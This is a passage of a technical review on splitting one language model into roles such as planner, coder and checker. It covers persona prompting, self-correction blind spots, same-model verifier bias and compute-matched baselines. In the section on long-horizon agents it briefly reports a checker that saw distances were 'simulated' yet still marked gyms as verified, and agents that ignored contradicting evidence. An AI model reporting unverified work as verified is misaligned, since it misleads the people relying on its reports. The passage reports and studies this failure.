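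Singh and colleagues attribute the gain to shorter contexts. The single agent handles plans, code and observations in one long conversation, and in long tasks it forgot the goal, used variables before defining them, or left out arguments. MALMM's planner and coder each have a shorter prompt and a narrower job. Consistent with this explanation, MALMM's advantage was largest on the task of stacking four blocks, where it succeeded in 28% of attempts, more than six times the single agent's rate.

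But a shorter context can't be the whole explanation, because the supervisor reads the entire conversation, and adding it helped at least as much as splitting the planner from the coder. Without a supervisor, the roles take turns in a fixed order, even when the coder has written broken or incomplete code. The supervisor can send such code back before the next role takes its turn, giving the coder another attempt. A simple rule could do the same for code that crashes, but it would miss code that runs and completes only part of the step.

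MALMM is therefore the best evidence among these systems that splitting one model into roles can help when the information stays the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of the role instructions, because the split also changed the text in the model's context and added calls that the single agent didn't get.

### Several critics instead of one

Multi-Agent Reflexion is a newer system that targets repeated errors. It builds on Reflexion, in which an agent writes a note about its failed attempt and then tries again. Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran Reflexion in *MAR* and found that the notes often restated the original mistake. In programming tasks, the agent repeated the same faulty loops and indexing errors. One task required a function called "double_the_difference" to add up the squares of odd numbers. After a failed attempt, the agent used its note to redefine the task based on the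 function's name, and its next attempt was further from the goal than the first.

The new system replaces the single note with a debate. For HotpotQA questions, the critics are a verifier, a skeptic, a logician and a creative thinker. For programming, they are a senior engineer, a tester and a code reviewer. Each critic diagnoses the failed attempt, and the critics then respond to one another for up to two rounds. A judge combines the results into one note for the next attempt. GPT-3.5 plays every role.

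| Benchmark | One attempt | Reflexion | Multi-Agent Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 100 questions | 32% | 44% | 47% |
| HumanEval, Python functions | 67.1% | 76.4% | 82.6% |

The HotpotQA gain is three questions out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. The scoring also rejects some correct answers. For example, the agent answered "Stone Brewing Co" where the answer key had "Stone Brewing", was marked wrong, and kept searching until it ran out of steps on the fifth attempt.

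The programming gain is larger, but the number of attempts differs. Reflexion had at most two attempts per function and the debate system had three. Reflexion's second attempt solved about 28% of the functions left after the first. If a third attempt solved the same share of the remainder, Reflexion would reach

$$76.4 + 0.28 \times (100 - 76.4) \approx 83\%$$

without any critics, slightly above the debate system's score. A third attempt would probably do a little worse than that, because the remaining functions are harder. Still, the extra attempt could account for most of the gain. The debates also tripled the number of calls, to between 300 and 400 per task.

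Ozer and colleagues write that the critics help the agent stop repeating mistakes, and support this with examples. They don't count how often either system repeated a mistake, so the higher scores are only indirect evidence for the claim.

### Training a model for its roles

Some teams train a model for its roles, which changes its weights, so their results don't test the effect of role prompts alone. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B as an actor, a judge and an editor. The model translates a task from ordinary language into a formal one, and a planning program called the solver then looks for a solution. The judge predicts whether the solver will accept the translation, and the editor repairs it using the solver's error messages.

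The trained model solved 70.8% of the tasks. The same base model, only prompted to revise its work after reading the solver's messages, solved 49.8%, and GPT-4o with the same prompt solved 54.3%. All three could call the solver at most six times per task. Training the base model for the roles therefore helped much more than prompting a stronger model.

*Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) describes a trained checker for the kind of error that InterAct's checker was meant to catch. In one example, a household agent went looking for an armchair instead of the sofa the task called for, and the checker rejected the action. The checker raised average success from 65% to 69% or 71%, depending on which model had generated its training examples. A version that read only the proposed action and the agent's reasoning, without the camera image, also reached 71%. The text apparently revealed most of the errors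 the checker could catch, probably because the agent's reasoning already described the scene.

### Whether the wording of a role raises accuracy

Many role prompts begin by giving the model an identity, or persona, such as "You are a Strict Code Reviewer". The simplest way to test a persona's effect is to add it to a question and change nothing else. In an early test, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) added personas to 2,410 factual questions for four families of models and found no improvement over using no persona (*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*).

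Later tests found that personas raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Personas such as "an expert in biology" improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. Llama-3.1-70B had the best result, improving on 37% of the tasks and getting worse on none when its persona was an expert in the specific topic. Gemma-2-27B, with a still narrower expert persona, got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on half as many.

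Irrelevant details also changed the results. Giving the model a name or a favorite color lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure uses the worst of several names or colors for each task, so a typical one would do much less harm. Still, if a study compares two role prompts using one wording of each, the difference may come from details unrelated to the role.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0% in their shortest form and 66.3% in their longest. On open-ended tasks, the personas improved scores for writing and extracting information but lowered them for mathematics and coding. When asked for the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, Mistral-7B answered correctly without a persona but made a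 counting error when prompted to act as a mathematics expert.

Personas changed a model's behavior more reliably than its knowledge. On one benchmark, a safety-monitor persona raised the share of harmful requests the model refused from 53% to 71%. Hu and colleagues suggest that personas strengthen habits such as format, tone and refusal, which a model learns when it is trained to follow instructions, but interfere with recalling facts.

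Almost any persona improved reasoning, coding and science scores for models trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning, and a persona with expertise in the subject did no better than a random one. The extra text seems to have helped regardless of the role it described, so a test of a role prompt should include an unrelated prompt of the same length for comparison.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports a similar split on 1,140 open-ended questions. Expert roles did best when people asked for advice, especially in medicine and psychology. Plain prompts did better when people asked the model to explain a concept in finance, law, science or technology. The roles mostly changed the style and content of answers and didn't make the models more capable overall.

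Wu and colleagues tested role wording on 12 tasks in a multi-agent system, where one model call, the manager, chooses which agent speaks next. With a role-play prompt for the manager, the system succeeded on 11 tasks using GPT-4 and 9 using GPT-3.5-turbo. With a plainer prompt that also contained the role descriptions and the conversation, it succeeded on 8 and 7. These differences of two or three tasks are too small to settle whether the wording helped.

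Most role prompts give the model a task as well as an identity. The code reviewer in Multi-Agent Reflexion has a title and a task, which is to check for logical bugs, syntax errors and poor style. The persona studies suggest that the title adds little accuracy, but they didn't test the task description. An experimenter could separate the two by deleting "You are a Strict Code Reviewer" and leaving the rest of the prompt and system unchanged.

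## Whether a model in a new role sees its own mistakes

Splitting one model into roles corrects errors only if the model can detect mistakes that it also produced. This is possible in principle, because the checker receives the actor's work as a message from outside. Experiments show that presenting the work this way makes a large difference when a researcher planted the mistake, but it seems to matter much less for the model's own mistakes.

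### The same error in a reply and in a message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models without a thinking phase the same errors in two positions. In one condition, the program wrote the error into the beginning of the model's own reply and let the model continue from there. In the other, the error was part of the user's message, and the model began a new reply. The question and the wording of the error stayed the same. If the model reaches the right answer with probability $P_{\text{own}}$ in the first condition and $P_{\text{user}}$ in the second, its blind spot is

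$$B = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}.$$

A blind spot of 0 means the position makes no difference, and a blind spot of 1 means the model corrects the error only when it comes from outside. The errors came from 286 trivial questions (one answer was that 1 + 1 is 3), 1,313 school-level problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had actually made.

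The average blind spot was 64.5%, so at that level a model that corrects an outside error 90% of the time would correct the same error in its own reply only about 32% of the time. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Tsui separately tested Claude Sonnet 4, which answered the trivial questions correctly 99.7% of the time when the user had made the error, but only 42.7% when its own reply began with the error.

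Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The example answers used to teach models to follow instructions are mostly polished text. In five collections of these examples, the median example had no word that signals a change of course, such as "wait" or "however". Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which do contain corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%.

The position of the text also measurably affects the model's internal activations. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between the two conditions and subtracted the result while the model processed an error in its own reply. On the altered school problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 2% to 31%, while a random change of the same size left it at about 3%. When the error was in the user's message, accuracy was 65%.

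Tsui suggests that systems with several agents may avoid part of the blind spot, because one agent's output reaches the next as outside input. This is probably the best argument for a same-model checker. But the program can get much of the same effect without a second call by adding "Wait" after the model's reply. On the altered school problems, the 14 models averaged 18% with the error in their own reply, 80% when "Wait" was added after it, and 88% with the error in the user's message. Thinking models had a small blind spot or none, so moving the error out of their own reply helps them less.

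### Moving a wrong claim out of the agent's thoughts

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on agents that write their reasoning in a thought block. They added one wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, to the agent's reasoning and let the agent continue for two turns. They kept only the tasks in which the agent failed to correct the claim, 30 for each combination of model and task type.

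Each of these tasks ended with the same instruction to the agent to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the agent's thought. The other conditions added an identical copy as a user message, as the output of a calculator tool, or in a system message labeled as memory. A separate model judged whether the agent explicitly rejected the claim. The table shows how often the agent rejected it in seven of the 12 combinations.

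| Model and task | Thought only | User message | Tool output | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, math | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, math | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, math | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B with thinking, math | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B, math | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

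In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside position raised the rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of these results remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the other two combinations, the agents already rejected the claim in at least two thirds of the baseline tasks. DeepSeek-R1, which Chen and colleagues tested on fewer tasks, rejected it every time in every position.

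The second copy also repeats the claim and draws attention to it, which alone might explain the increase. To test this, Chen and colleagues put the second copy in the same place but inside another thought block. Qwen2.5-72B then rejected the claim in 23% of the math tasks, compared with 17% in the baseline and 70% with the memory label, so repetition explains little of the increase.

In other variations, putting plain brackets around the second copy raised the rate to 33%, and other markings without a role raised it to 37% or 40%. The rate reached only 30% with a nonsense label in a system message, but 50% with the label "note" and 53% with "context". The system role therefore seems to add little by itself, and much of the effect must come from a label that identifies what kind of source the claim has.

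General warnings didn't help. When the final instruction told Qwen2.5-72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, it rejected the claim in only 3% of tasks, and when the instruction warned of wrong arithmetic, it never did. A role prompt that only tells an actor to distrust its own work is much like these warnings. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent can check the claim but has no practice in rejecting its own thoughts. A copy of the claim from outside those thoughts gives it something to dispute.

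However, rejecting the claim more often hardly improved the final answers. In the baseline, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right answer in 77% of the math tasks and Llama-3.3-70B in 70%, because they often recalculated without mentioning the planted claim. With the memory label, the rates were 80% and 57%. With the tool label, Llama explicitly rejected the claim in only 3% of tasks but got 87% of the answers right. With 30 tasks per condition, none of the changes in final accuracy was significant.

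The design also makes the agent's job easier than a real checker's. The agent was given the wrong claim on its own, whereas a checker has to find it among many right ones. Every claim the agent was given was wrong, so an agent that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Chen and colleagues note that they didn't measure how often the new position makes an agent reject a right claim. Without that rate, we can't tell whether the change would improve an agent overall.

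### Mistakes that the weights favor

Researchers planted most of the errors in these experiments. The model's weights probably already favor the right answer over a planted error, as with Gumaan's altered tool calls. The actor's real mistakes are harder for a same-model checker to catch, because it shares the weights that favor them.

Tsui also tested this harder case, using wrong solutions that three small models had written. When the program presented a model's own solution as the user's, the model reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems. Without the olympiad-level problems from one collection, the rate rose to between 10% and 13%. The test has no comparable figure for errors left in the model's own reply, because it used only errors that the model had left uncorrected.

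Tsui reads these percentages as a lower bound on the errors that a model knew enough to catch. They also directly estimate the share of errors that a role split recovers by calling the same weights a second time. They are far below the 88% for planted errors on school problems, though the two results aren't strictly comparable because the models and problems were different.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared how a model treats its own errors with how it treats other models' errors. They asked six small open models questions about medical images, then gave each answer to a checker that ran on the same model in a fresh context. The checker received only the image, the question and the proposed answer. Like the isolated corrector in AppWorld, it was protected from self-conditioning because it never saw the history behind the answer. On average, the checkers accepted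 71% of the wrong answers.

A model may accept its own wrong answers only because it is lenient with all wrong answers. To rule this out, Jin and colleagues had each of six models check wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model wrote them. Their statistical model adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a checker that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

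Part of the difference may come from a model's inability to answer the questions, rather than from a bias toward its own style. A model's own errors all come from questions that it got wrong, while other models' errors include some questions that it can answer. Whatever the cause, a checker that uses the same model is weakest on the answers that it should reject.

When a fresh call answered the question again without seeing the first answer, it still repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79% of cases. This was a worse check than asking directly whether the answer was right. It accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76% for the direct question.

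A narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues designed a procedure, MirageCheck, that uses the same weights in every step:

1. A fresh call answers the question without seeing the proposed answer.
2. If the two answers differ, the model turns the difference into a small visual question that would decide between them.
3. Another fresh call answers this small question from the image, without seeing either answer.
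4. A last call decides which of the two answers this observation supports, and the system keeps the original only if the observation supports it.

MirageCheck accepted about 40% of wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, was 61%, where guessing would give 50%. So a same-model checker improves when its question is narrow enough to have its own answer. InterAct's checker had such a question, since it only had to determine whether a list contained a pan.

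But the gain was modest when Jin and colleagues let each model use the verdicts to revise its answers over five rounds. With the ordinary checker, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, and at most 6% of the initially wrong answers in any dataset ended up right. With MirageCheck, accuracy after five rounds was 41.3%, so the better checker prevented the decline but brought no real improvement over the first answers.

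These were small models, and questions about medical images are an unfavorable case for checking. An equation is easier to check than to solve because the checker can substitute the solution, but to check whether a shadow is on the left lung, a model has to read the image again, which is the task it just failed. Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on general image questions.

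Results on text problems point the same way. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on mathematics, logic, puzzles and factual questions. They imagined a solver that keeps producing answers until a checker accepts one. In the long run, the accuracy of this system equals the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, so the benefit of checking is

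$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}.$$

Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, more when it checked answers from other models in its family, and most when it checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

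Self-checking barely helped the newer reasoning models, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If Lu and colleagues are right, a separate checker on the same weights mostly repeats a check that the actor has already made.

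### How much a different model helps

Using a different model as the checker doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would agree one third of the time. On another set, with up to ten options per question, the models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choices.

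Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did accurate models with no such connection. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. A wrong option may be plausible enough to mislead anyone, and a mistake in the answer key would make good models agree on an answer marked wrong. Still, shared errors skewed the grades when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked an error as correct whenever it would have made the same one.

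Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the effect of similarity from the effect of accuracy. Suppose two models accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. The probability that both accept it is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read verdicts on claims from the internal activations of 15 open models. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26 on average) than between models from the same family (0.36). Yet pairs from different families both accepted nearly as many false claims, 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type of classifier, they both accepted slightly more than pairs from the same family.

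Putting illustrative numbers into the formula shows why. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept the same false claim about 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with one that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. A more accurate checker can therefore help more than one that is merely different. This fits InterAct, where ChatGPT seems to have been better than the actor at telling objects apart.

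Lu and colleagues found a larger benefit from pairing models from different families than Gorbett and colleagues did, probably because Lu's checkers judged answers that a solver had written. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that neither model had produced, so their comparison leaves out the worst arrangement, in which a model checks its own answers.

Better actors also make errors that are harder to catch. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the answers that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes gave to school math problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The rate leveled off among the largest models. Since the checker stayed the same and came from a different company, the larger models' errors were probably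 more convincing.

On harder problems, the stronger checker GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers. But it also rejected about 15% of the right ones, since it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. If an actor is usually right, the harm from these false rejections can outweigh the benefit of catching its errors.

### When checking lowers accuracy

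Let $a$ be the share of an actor's answers that are right before any check. The checker detects a wrong answer with probability $d$, and the system then repairs it with probability $r$. The checker raises a false alarm on a right answer with probability $f$, and a false alarm turns that answer into a wrong one with probability $h$. If the system changes only the answers that the checker rejects, the new accuracy is

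$$a' = a(1 - fh) + (1 - a)\,d\,r.$$

The first term is the share of answers that were right and stay right, and the second is the share that were wrong and become right. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the same accounting with a single correction rate, which corresponds to $dr$, and a single corruption rate, which corresponds to $fh$. The equation is exact for any set of tasks on which someone has recorded both the answer before the check and the answer after it. Checking neither helps nor hurts when

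$$a = \frac{dr}{dr + fh}.$$

As an illustration, take $d = 0.6$, $r = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$ and $h = 0.5$. An actor with an accuracy of 0.73, the success rate of the ReAct agent in the InterAct experiment, improves to 0.82. An actor with an accuracy of 0.95 falls to 0.93. The break-even accuracy is about 0.91. The table shows what happens when one part of the illustration changes.

| Checker | Actor at 0.73 | Actor at 0.95 | Break-even |
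|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Detects every error ($d = 1$) | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Half as many false alarms ($f = 0.05$) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Repairs only 10% of errors ($dr = 0.10$) | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Better detection helps the weaker actor more than fewer false alarms do. Even perfect detection doesn't bring the stronger actor back to where it started, but halving the false alarms does. The last row uses a repair rate close to what Tsui measured when small models were given their own natural errors as external input. A checker with that repair rate would make both actors perform worse, unless its false alarms were rarer or easier to undo than in this example.

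The same arithmetic explains a well-known early result. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to 200 school math problems. As Reitich recounts, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Only 9 answers had been wrong, so the review could have corrected at most 9, and it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. In a second version, the program used the answer key to keep right answers out of the review. False alarms were then impossible, and the number of right answers rose to 195.

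This result comes from older models and shouldn't be generalized to current ones. The benchmark *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that newer models correct themselves more often, and that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 improve consistently over repeated revisions, though with diminishing returns. But newer models start from higher accuracy, which makes break-even harder to reach. On ALFWorld, for example, all seven recent models that Yu and colleagues tested score above the break-even point in the illustration.

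Which model provides help can matter more than whether a model gets help at all. Reitich gave one small model another's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and asked it to solve the same problems. When Llama 3.2 saw solutions from the weaker Mistral, it corrected 32 of its wrong answers but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 answers and made 10 wrong, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. If the same model plays both roles, neither role can benefit from a stronger partner in this way.

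Adding material to a revising call can also raise $h$. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 when given only the program, and 100 when also given supporting material from another model. A role that adds notes to every step therefore risks breaking correct work, even if nobody asks it for a verdict.

### Noticing an error without repairing it

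A model that detects more of its own errors doesn't necessarily correct more of them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured the two separately and found that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors, while a Claude model detected only 10%. Yet both corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper attributes this to stronger models making "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct on a second attempt. Rajput and colleagues similarly found that a better solver's errors are harder for a fixed checker to catch.

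A check can also get worse over repeated rounds. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own answers correctly 70% to 87% of the time, and they could often locate an error when the reasoning was split into discrete thoughts. This self-correction fixed more answers than it broke, but right answers that stayed in the loop became harder for the models to recognize with each round. If $f$ rises like this, stopping after one or two rounds may work better than continuing until the check passes.

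In long runs, agents may be worst at repairing their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs for evidence that contradicted the agent's mistake before the failure showed. It found such evidence in the records of 68 runs (72%), but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those 19, a checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

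Some part of the system flagged a deviation in 29 of the failed runs. It was the agent that had made the error, or the coordinator above it, in 17 runs, a tool or a checker in nine, and another agent in three. The agents usually responded to a problem by making a new plan or trying again. None of the 34 responses completely removed the effects of the mistake, and only four removed part of them. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the loop returned in another form.

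These counts understate what checkers can do, because the sample contains only failures. If a checker had caught the error and the agent had recovered, the run would have counted as a success and been excluded. The counts do show that a high $d$ isn't enough. Even after a correct verdict, the actor may plan its next step from a false thought still in its history.

### Checking the same answer several times

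Running a mediocre checker several times and keeping only the answers that pass every time works well if the checks fail independently. If a single check accepts half of the wrong answers, an eighth of them would pass three independent checks. But a checker that accepts an error because its weights favor that error will probably accept it again.

For another illustration, suppose the checker always accepts 40% of the actor's errors and accepts each of the others with a probability of 20%. The share of errors that pass $k$ checks is then

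$$m_k = 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2^k.$$

One check passes 52% of the errors, and three checks together pass 40%. If every error had an independent 52% chance of passing each check, three checks would pass $0.52^3$, or 14%. The last two columns show the effect on an actor that is right 73% of the time, if the checker never rejects a right answer.

| Checks | Errors that pass | Expected if independent | Accepted answers that are right | Expected if independent |
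|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 42% | 27% | 86% | 91% |
| 3 | 40% | 14% | 87% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.1% | 87% | 99.9% |

The first two checks provide nearly all the benefit. About 13% of the accepted answers will be wrong no matter how many more checks the system adds.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the checker accepts a particular error. The share of errors that pass $k$ checks is the average of $\alpha^k$ over all errors. Treating the checks as independent gives $\bar\alpha^k$ instead, where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of $\alpha$. The two are equal for one check. With more checks, the true share is higher whenever $\alpha$ varies from error to error, because the errors that remain after each check tend to be those the checker is more likely to accept. If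 the checker always accepts some errors, the share that passes can't fall below the share of those errors, however many checks are added.

Repeated checks also have more chances to reject right answers. If three independent checks each wrongly reject 10% of right answers, together they reject 27%. In one of Han's examples, a checker accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but some wrong answers almost always pass, while hardly any right answers pass that reliably. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 50% without a check to 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after 20.

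Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so the limit for a real actor and checker remains unknown. The first part of it is easy to measure. Someone needs to collect the actor's own wrong answers and run the checker twice on each, with random sampling. The correlation between the two verdicts is

$$\rho_v = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha)}{\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)}.$$

The correlation is about 0.62 in the illustration above, and it would be zero if every error had the same chance of passing. If it is high, Han recommends changing the model or giving the checker a tool or another source of evidence instead of adding more checks. Planted errors would be the wrong test material because they leave out the mistakes that the actor and the checker share.

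The limit itself is harder to estimate. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error weren't enough to distinguish a checker that always accepts a tenth of the errors from one that accepts that same tenth 97% of the time, but 50 were. The difference matters because repeated checks will eventually catch an error that passes 97% of the time, but will never catch one that always passes.

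## What splitting costs, compared with one agent given the same resources

A role split adds model calls, so a fair test compares it with a single agent that can use the same extra resources in other ways, such as longer reasoning, more samples, more steps or another attempt. Most of the role-split experiments, including *Three Roles, One Model*, had no such baseline.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison between a split agent and a single agent can hold equal: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Three checkers that run side by side take little more time than one but use three times as many tokens, so a comparison that gives both setups equal time can still give the split agent many more tokens.

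### A compute effect and a coordination effect

Let $p_{\text{team}}$ be the accuracy of a system whose calls read one another's output, and $p_1$ the accuracy of a single call with greedy decoding. Let $f(B)$ be the best accuracy that the same models and tools could reach within the team's budget $B$ without any such exchange. They could vote over independent samples, for instance, or reason for longer in one thread. The team's gain then has two parts:

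$$p_{\text{team}} - p_1 = \underbrace{[p_{\text{team}} - f(B)]}_{\text{coordination effect}} + \underbrace{[f(B) - p_1]}_{\text{compute effect}}.$$

This is true by algebra, but nobody can measure $f(B)$, because it is the best result of any possible arrangement. Any real baseline within the budget gives a lower bound on $f(B)$, so the team's lead over that baseline is an upper bound on the coordination effect.

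In one study that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed, five copies of a model debated their answers. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single run was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. A majority vote over the debaters' opening answers, before they read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time. The extra answers added about 7.6 points, and the debate then lost about 3.1 of them.

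The vote used fewer resources than the debate, since the debate had to produce the same opening answers before the agents could discuss them. If a baseline does at least as well as the team with fewer resources, that is enough to rule out a gain from coordination. Showing that there is a gain requires giving the baseline at least as many resources as the team.

Counting calls alone makes a team look cheaper than it is, because each call also reads the other agents' messages. If a reply makes up a fraction $r$ of the tokens in an ordinary call, a debate among $K$ agents over $T$ rounds costs as many tokens as

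$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

independent samples. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls, but with $r = 0.2$ they use as many tokens as 23 samples.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a debate with the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. The debate scored 56.7%, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% and used about 30% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. But the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Disagreement among samples helps identify answers that may be wrong, and the debate removed much of that disagreement.

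### What happened to 123 apparent gains

The same paper reanalyzes nine published studies covering 516 multi-agent configurations. For 318 comparisons, the studies reported both a single greedy call and a baseline that combined several samples. The multi-agent configuration beat the greedy call in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline.

Most of the 53 lost gains were small to begin with. By the paper's main estimate, only 15 had been too large to attribute to chance. The teams trailed single calls by 3.2 points on average, and sampled or budget-matched baselines by 4.2 points.

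These averages describe the nine studies, not the general success rate of role splits. Six of the nine were skeptical audits, and one study supplied more than a third of the configurations. Some sampled baselines used a different number of tokens from the team, and for 109 configurations the reported baselines weren't enough to tell whether coordination helped.

The evidence is thinnest for agents that act in an environment. Only 18 comparisons cover this kind of work, which here means software repair and command-line tasks. Each comparison uses 20 tasks, so a single task changes a score by five points. The team scored higher than the single agent in five of the 18.

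Voting is also a less natural baseline for an agent, because a program can take the majority of five answers to a question but not of five half-finished searches of a kitchen. It could sample several next actions and choose the most common, but the samples would share a history and any errors in it. It could also run several complete episodes, but it would need a way to recognize the successful one, and outside a simulator it may not be able to start over. For most agents, the practical baseline is therefore to allow more steps or longer reasoning.

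### Putting the roles into one conversation

Another way to test a role split is to run the same prompts in one conversation, with the same order of work. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, which proved that a single agent can in principle reproduce a same-model workflow, also ran this test. The program added each role's prompt to the end of the conversation and kept all the earlier text.

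The workflows came from AFlow, a system that automatically searches for a good arrangement of roles. Every role used GPT-4o-mini. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Separate calls | One conversation | Cost, separate calls | Cost, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | $0.39 | $0.28 |
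| GSM8K (school math) | 93.6 | 92.9 | $1.13 | $0.70 |
| MATH (competition math) | 55.6 | 53.8 | $2.34 | $2.04 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | $1.44 | $0.53 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | $0.77 | $0.35 |

One conversation is cheaper because the model can reuse its intermediate results for text it has already read, which are stored in a KV cache, while separate calls have to process shared text again. But the costs given for one conversation are estimates that assume ideal reuse. When the team ran Qwen3-8B on its own hardware, the cache saved almost no time: the AFlow workflow took 55 seconds per problem with separate calls and 54 seconds in one conversation. A single call that reasoned step by step took under 3 seconds and solved 83.5% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 86.8% for the separate calls.

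One conversation and separate calls scored about the same on most benchmarks. With OneFlow, the paper's own search method, which prefers fewer roles with longer prompts, one conversation matched or slightly beat separate calls on all six benchmarks. On TravelPlanner, a planning task with tools, one conversation had the same success rate as separate calls at a lower cost.

The exception is AFlow on HotpotQA, where the score fell from 72.1 with separate calls to 68.4 in a single conversation. Repeated runs differed by only a few tenths of a point, so this is unlikely to be noise. A plain prompt with no workflow scored 71.1, about one point below the workflow with separate calls and almost three points above the workflow in a single conversation.

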